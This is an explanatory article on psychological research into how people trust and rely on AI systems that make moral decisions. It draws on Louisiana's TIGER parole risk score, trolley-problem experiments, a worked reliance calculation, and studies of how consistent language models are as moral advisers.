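# Psychological biases in how people trust AI systems that make moral decisions

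## What it means to trust a machine with a moral decision

A moral decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) is an output that settles, or recommends how to settle, a question of harm, fairness, rights or duty to people. Algorithms already produce such outputs when they help choose who leaves prison early or which patient receives a donated kidney. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people accept machines in this role, whether they follow a machine's advice, and whom they blame when it goes wrong. This research uses the term AI broadly. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) apply it to any system that uses an algorithm or statistical model for work that usually takes human intelligence, which includes both chatbots and computerised risk scores for prisoners.

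### One risk score in several roles

About a decade ago, Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), a score that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. It draws mostly on facts a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations. One of its creators told ProPublica and Verite News, which investigated the score in 2025, that it was meant to steer high-risk prisoners towards counselling and job training.

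From 2018, the parole board treated the score as one factor among many. Alonzo Allen came before the board in 2021 with a moderate rating. His warden praised his work in prison, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. The score could also help prisoners. According to LSU, a low rating was part of the reason Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years. Then a 2024 law made a low rating a requirement for getting a hearing. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old with the same rating as Allen and a similar record, had his parole hearing canceled two months before it was due. At least 70 hearings were canceled this way between August and mid-December of that year.

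TIGER played different roles in Allen's and Alexander's cases. Until 2024, it advised the people who made the decision. Since then, it alone has decided whether a prisoner with a moderate or high rating may plead his case, though the board still has the choice for low-risk prisoners. A third possibility is delegation, in which someone who holds a decision hands it to the machine. A few board members had come close to that before the law changed, by refusing parole to everyone with a moderate or high score. The fourth is supervision, in which the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. A supervised TIGER would cancel hearings while an official reviewed the cancellations and restored any hearing that seemed wrongly cancelled.

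When a machine advises a person or works under supervision, the person can make the final decision. If that person does nothing, an adviser's recommendation has no effect, but a supervised system's decision stands. A machine can do exactly the same work when it decides alone as when someone delegates the decision to it, but delegation involves a person who gave the choice away and may want some distance from the result. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, call a machine that receives a delegated decision a moral proxy. They also expect that, outside fully autonomous driving, few machines will make dangerous decisions without any human supervision.

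Bonnefon and colleagues also distinguish between implicit moral machines, which have no moral values in their programming but can harm people through their mistakes, and explicit ones, which have to solve moral dilemmas. An algorithm that matches kidney donors with patients is explicit because it must weigh a patient's age against time on the waiting list and distance from the hospital. TIGER is implicit because it predicts reoffending, while a legislature makes the moral decision about what should follow from the prediction. Such a tool may correctly predict that 40 of every 100 prisoners in a group will reoffend without being able to identify which 40, so a person can accept the prediction and still object to using it in parole decisions.

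### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what one depends on it to do in a situation where it might not. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a system's decision, acting on its advice or handing it the choice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, gave the field its most familiar definition of trust and expected people to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was on average quite low, so someone who reports more trust in a machine than a colleague does will not necessarily rely on it more.

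Everett and colleagues describe a process that can fail at several points: a system has some actual trustworthiness, people form an impression of it from whatever cues they have, the impression shapes their attitude, and the attitude may or may not lead to action. The model in *Trust Us* concerns the last step, in which a person weighs their trust against the risk they perceive and forms an intention to rely on the system or not. For example, a parole board member who trusts a risk score may still overrule a low rating, because one violent crime by a released prisoner could end her career. A colleague who thinks the score is worthless may still go along with a high rating, since refusing parole exposes him to very little risk. Over five years, more than two dozen American states have come to parole fewer people, and an analyst told ProPublica that this was partly due to boards' fear of a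 public backlash.

People can honestly give one answer in a questionnaire and the opposite answer when they make a choice with consequences. A question about "AI" brings to mind a general idea, coloured by news and films, whereas a choice involves one recommendation about one case, perhaps with little time and no better adviser available. Everett and colleagues also point out that many questionnaire scales combine items on whether a person trusts the system with items on whether the system is reliable, and the reliability items are closer to an assessment of its abilities.

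Behavioural measures of trust can also be hard to interpret. In the trust game, which some researchers have adapted from economics, a player sends money to a partner who may send some back, and the amount sent measures trust. When the partner is an AI, it is unclear what the money is for. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a survey of 160 experiments in which people shared money with machines or helped them earn it; in 82% of them, the instructions didn't explain what happened to the machine's earnings. A small transfer might therefore reflect confusion as much as distrust. Whether to measure behaviour or attitudes depends on the question. Researchers need to measure reliance to learn how a risk score affects the prison population, but attitudes to learn whether the public consents to its use.

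Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system works reliably, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. People can have the first without the second. In the parole case, a score might predict well and still strike people as unjust because nothing a prisoner does in prison can improve it. Some philosophers think moral trust in a machine is a confusion. In their view, genuine trust requires the other party to have good will or a sense of obligation. A machine has neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. These philosophers may be right about the concept, but people still talk and behave as if they could trust an AI. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say and "I trust the moon" an odd one.

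It also matters whose attitude it is. Calvin Alexander neither trusted TIGER nor relied on it; the law applied it to him. The board members who use a score, the prisoners subject to it and the voters who read about it may all see it differently. In most of the experiments, the participants are in the voters' position.

Researchers have named several recurring patterns in how people respond to algorithms. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Its opposite, algorithm appreciation, is giving more weight to advice because one believes an algorithm produced it. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of checking other evidence, as when a board member reads the score but not the prisoner's file. Mind perception is the extent to which people see an entity as able to think and act (agency) and to feel (experience).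 Attribution of intent is explaining what a system did by ascribing goals or motives to it, such as saying that the algorithm "wanted" to keep a man locked up.

### The trolley cases

Parole decisions combine a forecast with a judgement about values, so when people object to a machine making them, it is hard to tell which part they object to. Many experimenters therefore prefer sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. The best known is the trolley problem, which *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) traces to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot.

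In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. A bystander can turn a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger off so that his body stops the trolley. Both actions kill one person to save five, but most people accept turning the switch and most reject the push.

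Utilitarian advice favours the best total outcome, so it recommends both flipping the switch and pushing the stranger off the footbridge to save the five. Deontological advice follows duties and prohibitions even when this leads to a worse outcome, and it forbids the push. Deontologists disagree about the switch. A strict ban on killing rules it out, but many would allow it because the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, while the push uses the stranger as the means. The footbridge case therefore separates the two kinds of advice more clearly. It also lets an experimenter keep the adviser the same and vary only the verdict, which helps to distinguish distrust of a machine from dislike of its advice.

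Researchers have adapted the problem for machines, most often as a driverless car that must either hit a barrier and kill its passengers or drive into people on the road. Real cars seldom face such a clear choice, but Bonnefon and colleagues note that they redistribute risk all the time. For example, a car that moves away from a truck on one side gets closer to a cyclist on the other.

### How a typical experiment works

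*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) describes a parole experiment that is a good example of the standard design. The study recruited 241 people from the United States and Canada on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 30 cents each. Participants were randomly assigned to see a picture of one of two decision-makers. One was a supercomputer called CompNet, which government agencies supposedly used for calculations and decisions. The other was a state committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Both groups read the same short account of what goes into a parole decision, including the convict's remorse and the testimony of victims. They rated how capable the decision-maker was of thinking, planning, feeling pain, feeling guilt and so on. They then rated whether it was appropriate for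 that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding.

Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, a difference in average ratings that is too large to be chance must come from the label, or from what the label brought to mind. The method is easy to adapt. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes a University of Helsinki study in which the character facing a trolley-like dilemma was a human, an ordinary robot, or one of two robots that differed in how human they looked. To measure reliance, an experimenter can ask for a participant's own judgement, present advice attributed to an AI or a person, then ask again and measure how far the judgement shifted. Instead of varying the label, Kramer and colleagues asked people directly who should make 18 kinds of decision, on a scale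 from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans".

The label's associations also create difficulties. Besides being human, the committee differs from CompNet in having several members, relevant training and a link to the community. In other vignettes, Bigman and Gray told participants that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the human had plenty. They saw the problem and repeated one of these experiments, about a drone strike, without those descriptions. Participants may also assume that a computer will make worse decisions, which is a different objection from not wanting it to decide at all. Several vignettes address this by stating how the decision turned out.

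These ratings don't decide whether anyone goes free or stays in prison. Participants read a few lines about an invented case for a small fee, so their answers are weak evidence of what a board member does with a real file. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people can answer differently when asked what a driverless car should do than when asked what they would want as its passengers. The Moral Machine experiment, the best-known study of driverless cars' moral decisions, collected answers from millions of people, but a large sample doesn't correct for its unrealistic scenarios, which made every collision unavoidable instead of giving probabilities.

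A study's date also matters. Kramer and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with computers making a given kind of decision tended to be more willing to let computers make it. So reactions to a picture of a supercomputer in 2018 may not hold for people who now ask chatbots about their personal problems.

An experiment can show that people rate a human and a machine differently without showing that they are biased. To call the difference a mistake, we would need to know how far each deserves trust, and the vignette usually leaves that out. Someone who prefers a committee because its members can question a witness may have judged well.

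Even allowing for all this, the findings conflict. Participants in studies like the CompNet one object to machines making moral decisions, and Everett and colleagues report strong public disapproval of autonomous weapons. Yet people also take moral advice from AI, and Louisiana's legislators allowed a risk score to rule out a hearing, which the bill's author defended as a way to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively". Part of the conflict comes from comparing unlike things, since a person can consistently say that no computer should decide who leaves prison and still find a computer's advice useful. But this cannot explain all of it, because participants in a cross-cultural preprint that Everett and colleagues discuss said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet updated their judgements similarly in response to both.

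## When trust in an AI's moral decision is warranted

A psychologist who calls someone's distrust of a machine a bias needs some account of how much trust the machine deserves. Researchers usually start with calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. Lee and See give the example of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship that ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capability, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

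Someone can trust a system the right amount on average but too much or too little in particular cases. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot, and poor specificity if a person extends it equally to everything the system does. For example, a parole board member may have good grounds for trusting TIGER, Louisiana's risk score, to sort prisoners by risk of reoffending, but she has none for trusting it to notice that one of them has changed since his arrest.

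Calibration also leaves out why a person trusts a system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a user who trusts a program because of its polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good predictions, so her trust may well match the program's performance. But it is unwarranted, because she would trust the program just as much if its predictions got worse. To test whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

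Jacovi and colleagues also hold that trust always concerns a particular commitment, which they call a contract, and that researchers have to state the contract before they can assess the trust. The contract may be to predict accurately, protect privacy or treat racial groups equally. People can get evidence that a system will fulfill its contract by following its reasoning, much as a patient might check that a doctor cites respectable studies. They can also look at its past test results, as long as the tests resemble the cases they want to use it for.

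On this account a person who trusts must have something to lose, which the participants who rated CompNet, the fictional parole computer, did not.

### The reliance rule

A reasonable rule is to follow an AI's recommendation when the expected moral harm from its mistakes is lower than that from one's own. The expected harm is the sum of p(e) × c(e) over all possible mistakes, where p(e) is the probability of making mistake e and c(e) is how bad that mistake would be. Bonnefon and colleagues describe policy reports that propose a similar rule, under which driverless cars would be allowed on the road once they are provably safer than the average human driver. Waiting for a perfect car also does harm, because a car that was better than human drivers could have saved lives in the meantime.

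Suppose a machine and a person judge the same 100 cases. Each case has two options, one of them right, and all mistakes are equally bad. The machine is right in 80 cases, and the person alone would be right in 70. She sees the machine's recommendations and accepts 74 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two options, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, which happens four times. She is therefore right in 78 cases, which is better than the 70 she would have got right alone and slightly worse than the machine's 80.

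The table divides these cases by whether she and the machine agree. It assumes that their mistakes are independent and that she always accepts a recommendation she already agreed with.

| Who is right at first | Cases | She goes with the machine | She ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the machine | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the person | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 0 |
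| Total | 100 | 90 | 78 |

If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have been right in 80 cases, so she should accept more of them unless she can find a better way of choosing which to reject. Many researchers would still say that she mostly over-relies on the machine, because 16 of her 22 mistakes come from accepting a wrong recommendation and only six from rejecting a right one. They use the definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), where over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

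Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments and proposed a different definition. They count only the cases where the person and the machine disagree, since acceptance means little when both gave the same answer. The person in the example follows the machine in 28 of 38 disagreements, or 74%. They compare that figure with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the machine. If nothing in the cases indicates when the machine is likely to be wrong, the ideal figure is 100%, and she under-relies on the machine.

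If the cases do contain such clues, an ideal decision-maker who could always tell who was right would follow the machine in exactly 24 of the disagreements and be right in 94 cases. The real person is right in 16 fewer. If she had still followed the machine 28 times, but in the best 28 disagreements, she would have been right in 90 cases. So four of the 16 lost cases come from how often she followed the machine, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and the other 12 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Trusting the machine more or less in general would fix only the reliance loss.

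Suppose the machine gets worse and is right in only 50 of 100 cases, while the person still accepts 90% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. She accepts 45 right ones and rejects five wrong ones, so she is right in 50 cases. She would have done much better alone. Even if all ten of her rejections were of wrong recommendations, she would be right in only 60 cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that, in general, a person's accuracy approaches the machine's as her acceptance rate approaches 100%.

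A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove bias, since accepting 90% of decisions was sensible with the better machine and a serious mistake with the worse one. A person shows bias when she has some evidence that a machine's reliability has changed but keeps accepting its decisions at the same rate. If she had no way to know that the machine had got worse, her continued acceptance was not a sign of bias.

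The example also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is seldom true of moral decisions. Suppose that releasing someone who then hurts another person is five times as bad as keeping a harmless prisoner locked up. The machine's 20 mistakes are ten needless detentions and ten harmful releases, which total 60 if each needless detention counts as 1. The person's 30 mistakes are 26 needless detentions and four harmful releases, which total 46. She should rely on herself, although the machine is right more often. Prison records can't show how much worse a harmful release is, but if it is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless detention, she should follow the machine.

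### Why moral decisions are harder to score

An algorithm that matches donated kidneys with patients depends on several kinds of judgement. One is a factual prediction of how long the kidney would last in each patient. Another applies an agreed norm, such as a rule against favouring patients by race. A third settles a contested question of value, such as how to weigh a patient's youth against time on the waiting list.

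Predictions are the easiest to check, because a hospital can compare them with what happened. But the record may be missing some outcomes. A parole board finds out whether the prisoners it released reoffended, but not whether the ones it kept in prison would have. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that it isn't trivial to provide objective evidence that a machine performs better than people.

No later event will show whether a machine applied a norm correctly. But when a moderation system removes a message as harassment, for example, people who know the rule can often agree on whether the message broke it. Researchers can treat that agreement, or an appeals panel's ruling, as the right answer and count the system's mistakes against it.

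When values are contested, there is no agreed standard for judging an AI's moral advice. A utilitarian and a deontologist would reach opposite verdicts on the same advice about the footbridge case. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, regard this as a basic problem for developers of such advisers, who have to choose an ethical theory to measure the adviser against without agreement on which one to use.

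Judging an AI's reliability can also involve contested values, even when it seems to require only counting errors. In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, an algorithm that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. Bonnefon and colleagues recount that COMPAS made the same number of mistakes about black and white defendants, but its mistakes about white defendants were more often in their favour, while those about black defendants were more often against them. Whether it was equally reliable for both groups depends on what fairness requires. Computer scientists have proposed many mathematical definitions of fairness and proved that some of them cannot all hold at once.

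A person can use the reliance rule for predictions and agreed norms, where she can estimate the machine's error rate and her own. On contested values, she can only estimate the expected harm using her own values or her community's, and someone with different values may reach the opposite answer without either being mistaken. She can often split the decision by using the machine's forecast and weighing the competing values herself. Louisiana's parole board could do this with TIGER until the 2024 law removed its power to do the weighing.

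### Four checks that need no agreed answer

Psychologists can look for faults in people's trust in a moral adviser even when nobody can say how much trust the adviser deserves, because some things should affect a person's trust and others shouldn't. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scale gives a different weight each time she steps on it knows the scale is faulty without knowing what she weighs.

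Trust should respond to evidence of reliability. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by changing how trustworthy an AI is and checking whether people's trust changes too. The test works for moral advice as long as the experimenter changes something that matters on any moral theory. For example, the AI could get the facts of a case wrong, or give opposite verdicts when the same case is reworded. If participants trust it as much as before, their trust doesn't depend on the quality of its advice. The same is true of a participant who starts with a low opinion of the AI and keeps it after a long run of careful, consistent answers.

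A piece of advice seems to deserve the same amount of trust whether it comes from a person or a machine. Trust that changes with the label alone is therefore suspicious, and the CompNet experiment and many later studies test for such changes.

A person's role should not make much difference to how far they trust an algorithm either. For example, a manager might think an algorithm good enough to decide which of his staff to dismiss but not whether to dismiss him, even though it is equally reliable in both cases. Roles can matter legitimately, because a person may know things in one role that they don't know in another, or may be harmed by different mistakes. A prisoner, for instance, knows more than the parole board about whether he has changed. Comparing trust across roles is therefore a fair check only if the experimenter keeps the information and the stakes as similar as possible.

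The remaining check is whether people trust a machine more when its verdict benefits them. A person may find a machine wise when it lets him keep some money and unreliable when it tells him to give the money back. An experimenter can test for this by reversing who gains from the verdict and keeping everything else the same. If the person's opinion of the machine reverses too, it was probably based on his own interest rather than on the quality of the machine's judgment.

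These checks can only find some faults. A person could pass all four and still trust a machine with terrible values far too much, as long as she trusted it consistently and for reasons unrelated to her own interests.

### Reluctance that accuracy would not remove

Even if a machine made better predictions than any parole board and never misapplied a rule, some people would object to letting it decide who leaves prison, and they would have some good reasons.

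One objection is that a machine cannot take responsibility for its decisions. A prisoner who loses at a hearing can reasonably want an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise and who will face consequences if the decision was careless. But an official can still take responsibility for an accurate machine, explain its decisions and hear appeals. The objection is therefore strongest where the institution has made nobody answerable for the result.

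Whether trust is warranted also depends on whether the AI has the standing to decide. A stranger on a bus may be right about how a mother should discipline her child and still have no right to do it for her. A parole board gets its authority from the law, and a private company's software does not gain that authority by predicting well. A legislature can grant it, as Louisiana's did in effect, though a prisoner might object that some decisions about a person's freedom should be made by people who can be persuaded.

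Philosophers have also questioned whether anyone should take moral views on testimony, that is, believe that something is wrong only because someone else said so. Most people take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a reliable friend said it was. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) used a case like this to argue that deference can give a person moral knowledge without moral understanding. Someone with moral understanding grasps why an act is wrong and can work out what follows in new cases. Hills thought understanding mattered because a good person should act for the reasons that make an act right.

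In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath treated the oddness as something to be explained. She has also argued that moral experts are hard to identify. A person can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day, but she has no comparable way to check a moral expert without relying on the moral views she already holds. The missing answer key is therefore a problem for the person asking for advice too.

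Paulina Sliwa (2012), in *In Defense of Moral Testimony*, replied that people ask for moral advice all the time and that there is nothing wrong with it. A person may know that she is too angry or too closely involved to judge well, and ask a friend whose judgement she has reason to trust. If she follows good advice because she wants to do the right thing, she deserves credit. Sliwa argues that when relying on moral advice seems odd, this is due to some other feature of the case, such as that the person should not have needed to ask.

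Defenders of AI moral advisers can accept much of what Hills said. Myers and Everett summarise their case as being that such an adviser would be available to many people at any hour, could predict the outcomes of different choices better than a person can, and would be free of the emotional ties that distort human judgement. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) compared it with the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial. Their adviser would show what the user's own moral principles imply in the case at hand, so it wouldn't need to settle contested values. A user who followed its reasoning might come to understand her own views better.

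An adviser that works from the user's principles will help a cruel person be cruel more consistently, unless its developers add limits. If they do, the adviser also works from the developers' principles. Myers and Everett doubt that developers would build advisers this personal, or that they should.

Annette Baier (1986) argued in *Trust and Antitrust* that trust is more than reliance because trust can be betrayed. On that view, a machine that fails can disappoint people but not betray them. Someone who wants his judge to care what happens to him has a reason to prefer a human, however accurate the machine becomes. He has the same reason to avoid human judges who don't care.

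These arguments make the label check less decisive than it first appears. Participants may take the label "computer" to mean that nobody will answer for a decision, or that the decision-maker has no standing to make it. A person who accepts a verdict from a committee but rejects the same verdict from a machine may be responding to those concerns rather than showing prejudice against machines. The label can also be evidence of quality, since someone who cannot assess advice directly may sensibly consider how well similar sources have done in the past.

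But not every argument justifies trusting humans and machines differently. Taking a friend's word gives a person no more moral understanding than taking a machine's, so Hills's objection applies to both. Accountability and standing do distinguish humans from machines, but mostly when the machine makes the decision. They matter much less when the machine only gives advice and the person remains responsible for what she does. A preference for the committee over CompNet is therefore easier to defend than a preference for a human adviser over a machine that gives the same advice in the same words. A real friend's advice may deserve more trust because of a long history, but the human adviser in a vignette is usually a stranger.

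An experimenter can also test whether people prefer a human decision-maker because a human can be held accountable. The experimenter tells some participants that a named official will answer for the machine's decisions and hear appeals. If those participants still prefer the human by the same margin as the others, accountability was probably not their reason.

### How reliable language models are as moral judges

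The machine in the worked example had a known error rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it isn't clear that one is possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists some of the obstacles. Moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one. A sensible answer from a model is therefore weaker evidence that its next answer will be sensible than it would be from a person with settled views.

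Researchers can still check whether a model is consistent. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave models realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with people's. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, usually endorsing inaction. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so their advice about the same act could depend on how the question was worded.

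The two findings differ in how much they count against the models. Utilitarians consider omission bias a mistake, but many deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and they might prefer the models' answers to the participants'. No moral theory makes the right action depend on whether the question asks about acting or refraining, so we can fault a model for changing its answer with the wording even if we disagree about which answer is right. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both tendencies in more naturalistic cases, where human participants showed neither.

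The models named in the preprint, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, are now old, having been released in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o's different result on the "no" answers suggests that this fault need not be permanent. Later work has found other kinds of inconsistency. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. Xu, Zhu and Yan gave nine models dilemmas in 50,400 trials and varied protected attributes, the kind of personal characteristic that discrimination law covers. Every model showed significant biases, but their direction varied with the model and the dilemma, so a user could not correct for them by assuming that models favour one group.

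A good adviser should also change its mind when given good reasons, but not otherwise. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested this on nine models with factual and moral questions that had two possible answers. Before each question, they inserted a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most respondents favoured one option. Sometimes this was the answer that the benchmark counts as right, and sometimes it was the other one. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers after a helpful note and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers after a misleading one. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%.

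Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot tell good pressure from bad on moral questions, but the models' accuracy before any pressure seriously weakens this interpretation. Their initial moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. If a model's first answers have no connection with the benchmark's, it has no basis for treating a push towards the benchmark as better than a push away from it, so one would expect it to yield to both at equal rates. Even on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that the models matched the benchmark only about half the time. The questions, their format or their official answers may be at fault as well as the models.

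The results show that some models are easily swayed. After a strong misleading note, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its matching moral answers, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4o and 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Asking for brief reasoning first raised the average rate across the nine models from 37.1% to 50.7%. Telling the models to judge independently lowered it to 16.3%, but they then rejected helpful notes about as often as misleading ones. The models are also older (the strongest was GPT-4o), and the study concerned claims about experts and majorities, not sycophancy, the related but separate tendency to agree with the user.

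Zhu and Lazar think researchers have become too pessimistic. They reanalysed MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which professional philosophers wrote rubrics, lists of the points a good analysis of a dilemma should make. When asked for an open-ended analysis, strong models had captured only about 60 to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models essays, so they asked models to write rubrics too. On a sample of 100 cases, the rubrics of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. The models also raised many considerations that the philosophers had left out.

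The researchers then examined the philosophers' criteria and found that 44% were too specific by the benchmark's own standards, for example because they required a particular line of argument. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models on the original open-ended analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This is good evidence that the earlier scores understated what the models could do. It is less clear by how much, because GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites, another model reviewed them, and a third scored the answers, so the result depends on language models' judgments of what counts as a good moral point. Small models did almost as well as large ones, and Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. The test is probably too generous to distinguish good moral reasoning from a thorough list, though it is also possible that moral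 reasoning is easy for machines.

Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They accept that their method doesn't properly test whether a model's final recommendation follows from the considerations it has listed, and that a model may do well on rubrics but still fail when it has to identify what matters without help or ignore irrelevant framing. The sceptical studies mostly tested verdicts, which they found to be sensitive to wording, pressure and irrelevant detail, so the two sets of results are compatible. People currently have better grounds for trusting a language model to point out what they may have overlooked in a dilemma than to tell them what to do.

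## Rejecting machines as moral decision-makers because they seem to lack a mind

Participants knew nothing about the accuracy of CompNet, the fictional parole computer, yet on average they rated it as clearly unfit to decide who leaves prison. Bigman and Gray attribute this reaction to mind perception. People see machines as having a limited ability to think and almost no ability to feel, but believe that moral decisions require both.

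The capacity to think and plan (agency) matters because making a moral decision requires understanding its consequences. People blame children less than adults partly because they see less agency in them. Psychologists had mostly connected the capacity to feel (experience) with who deserves protection. For example, people who see less feeling in animals are more likely to eat meat. Bigman and Gray proposed that experience also affects whom people accept as moral decision-makers, because empathy seems central to moral judgement and a machine that has never felt pain cannot empathize with someone in pain.

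On five-point scales, participants rated CompNet 2.73 for agency, compared with 3.88 for the human parole committee. For experience, they rated CompNet 1.20, close to the lowest possible score, and the committee 3.70. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) still gives the perceived lack of feeling and of a human mind as reasons to expect people to resist moral influence from language models, though it takes both reasons from earlier research.

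### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

Bigman and Gray first ran six studies that compared a machine with a human facing the same decision. In all six, they asked participants the same questions as in the CompNet experiment about whether the decision-maker should decide, and combined the answers into a permissibility score from 1 to 5.

In Study 1, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. The driver's average rating was 4.33 and the program's was 2.80. This is a very large gap, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings) of 1.60. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random person rating the program would give a higher score than a random person rating the driver only about 13% of the time.

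The parole study (Study 2) found a gap of almost the same size. In the surgery studies, a car had hit a child named Jason, who would probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decided to operate. In the military studies, a drone over Baghdad spotted a man in a crowded suburb who matched the description of a known terrorist, and either Colonel Jones or CompNet decided to fire a missile.

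| Study | Decision | Outcome | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| 2 | Parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| 3 | Surgery | Jason dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Drone strike | Four children die, terrorist survives | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
| 4, repeated without describing compassion | Drone strike | Same as above | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.12 |
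| 5 | Drone strike | Failure for some participants, success for others | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| 6 | Surgery | Jason recovers fully | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |

People objected to machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, which suggests that they weren't objecting only because they expected a machine to decide badly. In Study 5, the successful missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians. Success raised the ratings of both the human and the machine, but the gap between them didn't change significantly. In Study 6, Jason regained control of his body, but participants still thought it less permissible for HealthComp to have made the decision than for Dr Jones.

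So the aversion isn't just a fear of how the case at hand will end. It could still be a fear of bad outcomes in other cases, because the questions asked whether the machine should make "these decisions" in general. Participants may have thought that HealthComp got lucky with Jason and would do worse than a doctor with other children, just as a passenger whose drunk driver gets her home safely can still think that he shouldn't drive. To rule this out, an experimenter has to tell participants how the machine performs over many cases, as Bigman and Gray did in Study 9.

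These studies also didn't compare moral decisions with other kinds, so they can't show that the aversion is specific to morality. Their participants judged as outsiders, and someone who has to make a painful decision herself may feel differently about giving it to a machine.

### What mediation analysis can show

Bigman and Gray tested their explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could run through an intermediate variable. In the parole study, the total gap in permissibility was about 1.6 points, and the gap in agency was 1.15 points. The published figures imply that, among people who saw the same decision-maker and gave it the same rating for experience, permissibility rose by about 0.68 points for each point of agency. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.68 gives 0.78 points of the permissibility gap that could run through agency. The same calculation gives 0.18 points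 for experience, which leaves 0.64 points unexplained. In most of the other studies, the unexplained part was too small to distinguish from zero.

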